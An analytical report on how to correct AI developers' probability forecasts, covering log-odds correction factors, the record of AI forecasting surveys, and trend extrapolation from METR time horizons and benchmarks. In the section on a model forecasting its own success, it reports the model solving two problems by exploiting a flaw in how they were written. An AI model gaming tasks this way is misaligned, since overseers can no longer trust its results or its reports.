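A stated 90% has log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20. Multiplying by a factor of 0.6 gives 1.32, which corresponds to odds of about 3.7 to 1, or 79%. A factor below 1 moves every forecast towards 50%, so it also raises low probabilities. A factor above 1 does the opposite. If a developer says there is a 5% chance that its next model will have some dangerous ability, a factor of 0.6 raises this to 15%.

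The factor comes from past forecasts. Mandel and Barnes tried every value from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and chose the one that made the Canadian forecasts best calibrated, which was 2.2. This cut the average gap between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. For the other groups, we can calculate the factor that would correct a single point on their record:

| Group | What the record shows | Factor | A developer's 90% becomes |
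| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NATO-country officials | 90% forecasts were true 57% of the time | 0.13 | 57% |
| NATO-country officials | 10% forecasts were true 32% of the time | 0.34 | 68% |
| Good Judgment Project, by Friedman's account | 95% forecasts were true about 85% of the time | 0.59 | 78% |
| Good Judgment Project, by Moore and colleagues' account | 95% forecasts were true 90% of the time | 0.75 | 84% |
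| Canadian analysts | best fit to all forecasts | 2.2 | 99% |

A factor of 0.6 is a reasonable middle value, but the same forecast can come out anywhere from 57% to 99% depending on which group is chosen.

The officials need two different factors because they were especially prone to believing false statements, and a single factor can't correct an error that runs in one direction. It can't correct the clinical investigators' forecasts about timing either, since multiplying the log-odds by a positive factor never moves 72% below 50%. Some researchers therefore add a second number, which raises or lowers all the log-odds by the same amount. We would have to divide the investigators' odds by about 17 to bring their average timing forecast down to what happened, and the same division would turn a developer's 90% into 35%. That reduction is probably too large for a software project, which doesn't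 have to recruit patients, but a reader should consider some reduction of this kind whenever a developer promises something by a date.

### Why pooled forecasts often need a factor above 1

Averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too cautious, even when the individual forecasts are not. Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014).

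Averaging people's forecasts can pull the result towards 50%, partly because errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best possible forecast is 99%, someone can be too low by 50 points but too high by only one. Using the median avoids this problem.

The other reason affects the median too. Sensible forecasters know they are missing some of the evidence, so they stay closer to 50% than they would if they had all of it. But the group has more of the evidence than any one member. 80,000 Hours' interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* includes Tetlock's example of several advisers who all say 70% for different reasons. Suppose there are three advisers, who started from even odds and have fully independent evidence. Each one's evidence favours the event by 7 to 3, and multiplying the three ratios gives 343 to 27, or 93%. This is the same as applying a factor of 3 to the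 70%. If all three had relied on the same report, the answer would still be 70%.

Baron and colleagues used 80 questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project to estimate how much more extreme combined forecasts should be made. The best correction factor for the average forecast was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert and 3.08 among the rest. For the median forecast, the factors were 1.78 and 2.34. The more expert group needed less correction, presumably because its members already had more of the evidence. The team has also found cases where the best factor was below 1, meaning that forecasts should be made less extreme, probably because the original judgements were much too extreme.

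These factors are not meant for a single executive's forecast. They may not suit a survey of a company's staff either, because colleagues who use the same model and see the same test results have much less independent evidence than thousands of volunteers. The Canadian forecasts fall between individual and group forecasts, because each had one main author but managers and colleagues contributed. That may be part of the reason they needed a factor above 1.

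### Applying a group's correction to one developer

A developer may not resemble the group. Individuals varied widely even in the Good Judgment Project, where untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.4. If overconfidence followed a bell curve, about a third of these people would have been underconfident, and lowering their confidence would have made their calibration worse. Some of that spread is luck, since the average forecaster answered only 65 questions. But Prieto also found that calibration varied a lot between staff, and advised them to look at their own records before adjusting. Mandel and Barnes warn other intelligence organisations not to borrow their correction without first studying their own forecasts.

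*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* adds that correcting a bias requires knowing its direction and size. Intelligence agencies train analysts to avoid overconfidence, but this training almost ignores underconfidence, so it could make already cautious analysts even less informative.

A reader who leaves a forecast unadjusted is still using a factor of 1, which assumes that the developer is perfectly calibrated. A one-off forecaster has no record to support that assumption, so a group's record is the best guide available, and sometimes it applies to nearly every member of the group. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials he studied would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

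We can also compare the costs of being wrong. If events happen with frequency $f$ and someone forecasts $p$, the avoidable part of their average Brier score is $(p-f)^2$. Here is that cost for a reader who keeps a developer's 90% and for one who lowers it to 79%:

| How often the developer's "90%" events really happen | Cost of keeping 90% | Cost of using 79% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57%, like the officials | 0.109 | 0.048 |
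| 90%, perfectly calibrated | 0 | 0.012 |
| 99%, like the Canadian analysts | 0.008 | 0.040 |

If the developer is either like the officials or perfectly calibrated, the correction helps on average when the chance that it is like the officials is above one in six. If the developer is either like the officials or like the Canadian analysts, that chance has to be above about one in three. I think most one-off forecasts meet both conditions, but no study has measured this for AI developers.

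Choosing the factor therefore remains a judgement. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes a similar problem with pooled forecasts, where the factor is an extra number the analyst can adjust. A reader who already distrusts a developer can always find a group that justifies a low factor. It helps to choose the group before looking at the forecast and to give the result for two factors. With factors of 0.34 and 0.75, for example, a developer's 90% becomes a range of 68% to 84%.

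## How past forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

Forecasts about politics, war and medicine are only a rough guide to the mistakes people make when forecasting AI. Since 2022, researchers have also asked large groups to forecast AI progress, and enough of those questions have resolved to show that most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exception is the leaders of AI companies, who tended to predict dates that were somewhat too early.

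### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to do:

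| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

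Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this may be because they were optimistic about their own technology, and that optimism happened to be right for AI. Experts also predicted faster progress than the superforecasters on the climate questions, and there they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the true figure was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million,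 and the true figure was 0.01 million.

The tournament's overall scores are a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change does well on those, but it would have been wrong on all four AI questions.

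### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest produced much more accurate forecasts. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that it had 421 respondents and was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most had heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and they weren't typical of AI researchers or the public. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

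| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
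| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less remarkable than it looks, because people who answered after seeing a new score raised it considerably. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this score was already higher than the median forecast made before the announcement, which was for a year later.

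Epoch AI was most struck by how far respondents had underestimated revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies' true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But that doesn't fully explain the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times in a year.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many respondents had doubted that models could invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the higher rating also applied if a model could give real help to people with only basic training, and these respondents expected that to take longer than it did.

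Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had almost no correlation with views about long-range risks. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone's date for AGI is right.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that it surveys every month, which should eventually give each member a record that others can score. The panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI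 company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

Some forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the difficult programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

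Progress that the experts had expected to take five years seemed to have taken a few weeks. However, a reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best models before it had solved one each. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts were clearly wrong about the score, but it is less clear how much they underestimated the model's ability.

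Forecasters underestimated AI progress on other questions too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a member of the panel, had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people's, but AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

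The panel has partly adjusted its forecasts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

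The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, which is still decades later than the dates company leaders give. Under the question's unusual resolution rule, AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. The institute also defined AGI for the panel as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Settling the question by vote avoids the kind of argument that followed Huang's announcement, but it makes panel members predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

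### What AI researchers expected in mathematics

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2022, the median researcher expected a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. When the organisers asked instead when all occupations would become fully automatable, the answer was 2116. The two questions describe similar outcomes, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

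In December 2024 the project surveyed researchers again, and 1,580 who had published at leading conferences responded (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). One question was when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd notes that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

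We can't tell from a median of 2054 how likely the researchers thought 2026 was. If we assume that they gave every year the same chance, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Giving a 4% chance to something that then happened would be a serious error but not an absurd one, because events with a 4% chance do happen. But this wasn't just one lucky proof, because AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

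Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That bias would make the forecast dates too early, but the respondents' dates for mathematics were far too late.

Other forecasters did little better. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or below and a quarter put it at 81% or above. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He writes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

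*2025 in AI predictions*, a list of public predictions with verdicts, includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. The list correctly marks the prediction "false", but McLau was about nine months too early, while the median researcher was about 28 years too late.

### Company leaders and the choice of statements

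In his October 2026 comparison, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though "only a little". He suggests that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months.

The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, gives a much worse impression. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked four of them as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders:

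- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Only one of these forecasts came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about AI, had forecast in a bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The top of the site's front page doesn't name who runs it. Each entry has a written grading rule and links to dated evidence, and two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, grade forecasts without seeing the site's verdicts. That is more careful than most commentary on forecasts. The weak point is the choice of forecasts, because the site sets out to log "the loudest public predictions about AI". Extreme predictions probably get more notice, and they fail more often. Even without that problem, one correct forecast out of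 five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 4% to 62%.

Whether a forecast counts as a miss also depends on the grading rule. The ledger's fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger's test is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which shows that hospitals still needed them but not whether the software had become better than they were, as Hinton predicted.

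Todd's assessment and the ledger's results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The ledger records whether a forecast came true on time, while Todd judges how late the event was. If leaders say six months and the event takes six to 18, they will miss almost every deadline, and the ledger will score them the same as forecasters who were completely wrong. Readers deciding whether to plan around a company's date need the ledger's measure, but they need Todd's to judge whether the company understands where its technology is going.

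The choice of measure can also change how accurate a forecast appears. Todd relies mainly on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their staff's real work. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark results were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The horizons implied by the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which uses measures chosen by the scenario's own writers, found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how well it would do in messy work.

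AI revenue grew faster than even AI Digest's optimistic respondents expected, which would be surprising if AI were good only at tests. Customers evidently find it useful for something, although that may be large numbers of short tasks.

The most important company forecast hasn't been settled yet. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, which is only now falling due. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. Most of the statements that could be judged so far, by Todd or in the ledger, were short-range, and leaders may be better or worse at long-range ones.

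### A model that forecast its own success

Each of these verdicts rests on a handful of outcomes. By contrast, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) checked a hundred similar forecasts made by one forecaster, the AI model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. In each forecast, the model predicted whether it could solve a given mathematics problem.

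In August 2026 the team asked the model to list 100 open problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The problems had to be in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved spaces, with half of them obscure and half moderately well known. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them until 1 September. The team checked the model's solutions with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

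Thirteen of the 100 problems were excluded. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three weren't clear true-or-false questions, and the model had answered two by exploiting a mistake in how the question was written. On the other 87, the model's average forecast of its chance of success was 61.7%. If its forecasts had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 problems, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

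| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts were badly calibrated, but they separated solved from unsolved problems somewhat better than chance. When one solved and one unsolved problem were picked at random, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Khaitan and colleagues found that it often reduced a problem to a simpler one and wrongly treated this as being close to a proof.

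Like this model, the doctors who forecast their own clinical trials had some ability to tell more likely outcomes from less likely ones but were far too optimistic. The errors were also similar in size, since matching the results meant dividing the doctors' odds on timing by about 17 and this model's odds by about 14.

Part of the problem may be that the model chose its own questions. If a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates its chances, and it keeps only the problems that look easiest, many of those will be ones where it overestimated. A company that announces only the abilities it is most confident about would have the same problem.

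The 87 forecasts together clearly show overconfidence, but a single failure at 61.7% would not have been enough to tell. If the problems were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do this badly about once in a trillion trillion attempts. But some problems were closely related, and one argument solved three of them, so the real chance could be much higher.

### Why these results are not many independent tests

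The same problem affects the evidence about human forecasters. The four AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament all depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so they were not independent. If they had been, we could multiply each group's probabilities to get the chance of all four outcomes, which would be about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. That would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the pace of improvement alone decided all four outcomes, we have only one test, and it favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, depending on which question we use.

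The surveys overlap in the same way. The tournament, AI Digest's survey, the expert panel and the survey of researchers have different designs, but they all cover the years 2022 to 2026, and the same faster-than-expected progress made most of their AI forecasts too low. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. The new pace continued, which made several of his forecasts too low.

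Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar compromise. In January 2026 she predicted that METR's time horizon at 50% success, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast much too low. Although that estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours, her case suggests that even a forecaster with a good record can make the common error of underestimating progress. She had come third among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey.

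Forecasters have also overestimated some kinds of change. The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, and AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about AI. So the record is better evidence that people underestimated AI abilities in these particular years than that forecasters underestimate change in general.

### What past errors justify for the next forecast

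Suppose a reader is unsure whether forecasters have a lasting tendency to underestimate AI, and gives even odds. With such a tendency, AI beats the median forecast 80% of the time, and without it 50% of the time. The reader then learns that AI has beaten ten forecasts in a row. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on independence:

| How the ten results are related | Chance that the tendency is real | Chance that AI beats the next median forecast |
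| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten independent surprises | 99% | 80% |
| Two surprises shared among the ten | 72% | 72% |

Even the more cautious calculation justifies adjusting outside forecasts of benchmark scores upward. It is reasonable to think that AI will more likely than not beat the forecasters' median, and to take the upper part of their range seriously. This applies less near the top of a benchmark's scale, where little room for improvement remains. Respondents to AI Digest's survey overestimated the score on only one test, SWE-Bench Verified, where their forecast of 88% was close to the practical ceiling.

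The adjustment should also be smaller for forecasters who have already made it themselves. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Someone who adds the average error from 2022 to a forecast from late 2026 may be correcting the same mistake twice.

The record suggests that capabilities promised by company leaders tend to arrive late. Todd's rule multiplies the waiting time by between one and three. Anthropic made its forecast of powerful AI in March 2025, about 22 months before the start of 2027, so the rule gives a range from January 2027 to September 2030. Todd's rule is about six-month statements, so applying it to a 22-month forecast is a stretch, and a range of almost four years is about as precise as the evidence allows.

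A developer may instead say that its models won't have some dangerous ability soon. Past errors are a reason for worry here, because people who expected AI to improve slowly were usually wrong. For example, AI Digest's respondents gave only a 30% chance to a higher rating for weapons risks, which OpenAI adopted within the year. A reader should therefore expect the abilities a developer promises to arrive later than it says, and the dangerous abilities it says aren't coming soon to arrive earlier than it suggests. The adjustments differ because a developer making a promise is forecasting the success of its own plans, while its reassurances are the kind of forecast that has most often been too low.

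## Making an independent estimate for comparison

The corrections for expert bias and for past errors about AI start from the developer's own number. A reader can also set that number aside and make a separate estimate from public data. For an ability that somebody measures regularly, this takes five steps:

1. Choose a measured quantity close to the claimed ability.
2. Find how fast it has been changing.
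3. Extend that trend to the forecast's date.
4. Widen the range to allow for a change of trend.
5. Ask how far the measure stands for the ability itself.

### What the time horizon measures

Many forecasts are about how much work an AI can do unaided, and the best-known measure of this is the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

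$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published the results. Those two figures give a $b$ of about 0.8, and the same curve puts the 90% horizon at about nine minutes. A forecast that gives a time horizon without a success rate is therefore very hard to check.

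METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work on its own. The AI often finishes several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who knows the code well might need much less time.

The measure is weakest for long tasks. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, used 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

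### Extending the trend

In late 2025 the leading model on this measure was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then 13 months later, at the end of 2026, it will be

$$5 \times 2^{13/d} \text{ hours.}$$

A doubling time of 6.5 months gives two doublings, or 20 hours. A doubling time of four months gives 3.25 doublings, or about 48 hours. Both are defensible, because the measured pace depends on how far back one looks. These are the doubling times in METR's January update and what each implies:

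| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 110 hours |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from just under three hours to just over 12. Even if the doubling time had been known to be exactly 6.5 months, the forecast for the end of the year would have ranged from about 11 to 49 hours.

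Ajeya Cotra made her median forecast of 24 hours on 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR published those doubling times. Starting from five hours, her median corresponds to a doubling time of 5.7 months. Her 20th percentile, about 15 hours, corresponds to 8.2 months, and her 80th, about 40 hours, to 4.3 months. Her median was reasonable on the data she had, since METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, which leads to 26 hours. For the January update, METR revised the tasks, changed its testing software and measured fewer models. Together these changes shortened the doubling time to 131 days and raised the extrapolation to 41 hours.

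In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Taken literally, this meant that the horizon had more than doubled in two and a half months. But the 95% interval was wide, and its low end, 5.3 hours, was METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the set's 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time.

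Extrapolating ten months from the new starting point of 12 hours gives 35 hours on the slow trend and 68 hours on the four-month trend. Cotra's revised guess was more than 100 hours, assuming it could still be measured.

METR has since added much longer tasks and published the results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. A working week is roughly 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year. Her median was therefore too low, but this doesn't discredit her range, since one outcome in five should land above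 the 80th percentile.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error matters little for predicting METR's next figure, because it affects the old and new figures alike, but it matters a lot for predicting when an AI will manage a real month of work.

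### Why percentages need log-odds

Most benchmarks report a percentage, and a straight line through percentages soon gives impossible answers. A test on which the best score rose from 20% to 50% in a year would reach 110% two years later. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, slow near 0%, fast in the middle and slow again near 100%. Converting each score to log-odds, as with the probabilities earlier, turns that curve into a straight line:

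$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = ax + b$$

Here $y$ is the score and $x$ is the date. The table shows how much difference this makes for three invented benchmarks:

| Scores in the last two years | Next two years, straight line | Next two years, log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2%, 5% | 8%, 11% | 12%, 26% |
| 20%, 50% | 80%, 110% | 80%, 94% |
| 80%, 90% | 100%, 110% | 95%, 98% |

The first row deserves the most attention because developers' forecasts are often about things that AI can barely do yet. On a new benchmark, a straight line will probably underestimate progress. But when scores are near zero, one or two extra correct answers can change the log-odds slope a great deal.

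The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 8% of a test's questions have wrong answers in the key, dividing each score by 0.92 before applying the formula corrects for this. Equal steps in log-odds are also not necessarily equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* describes a rival whose chance of beating you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% to 88%. The log-odds rise by one each time, but the rival didn't necessarily learn the same amount of mathematics each time.

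### A test of six methods

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of extrapolating. Two predicted a benchmark score directly, from a model's release date or from the computing power used to train it. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. That measure was either the model's Elo rating, which comes from people comparing two models' answers and choosing the better one, or PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.

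The team sorted 38 existing models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This is called backtesting. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models of their time, in percentage points:

| Starting from | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
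| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on the date were more accurate than those based on computing power in both two-step versions. Dates are also easier to get, since companies have mostly stopped publishing how much computing power they use. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be.

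In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used the route from date to Elo to score to predict three benchmarks for January 2026. The low forecasts assumed simple software around the model, and the high ones assumed the best that anyone had built. The last column gives the scores at the end of 2025 that Epoch AI used to judge AI Digest's survey:

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
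| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was six points too high, and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast was the furthest off. Its central estimate had AI matching the experts around December 2026. AI matched them at least a year earlier, which was still within the 95% range of August 2025 to May 2033. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that little effort had gone into getting the best performance from the models behind their RE-Bench data, and that the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might speed up progress.

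AI Digest's respondents, who forecast at about the same time, gave median forecasts of 88%, 62% and 1.1. A curve that anyone could fit in an afternoon was about as accurate as the median of these several hundred interested people on the first two benchmarks, but much less accurate on RE-Bench.

### When a trend breaks

OpenAI recently published a clear example of a trend that broke. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

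$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 47% would have a loss of 0.76.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

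Someone who extended the old line in January 2026 would have expected the next 0.1 fall in loss to take four and a half years. At the new pace, it takes less than eight months. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and it forecasts "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new pace and 2.7 years at the old one.

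Whether the new pace will last depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast fall would end when that research had all been applied. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are small. The catch-up explanation seems hard to rule out, because there are only 13 models and only the latest ones set the new slope.

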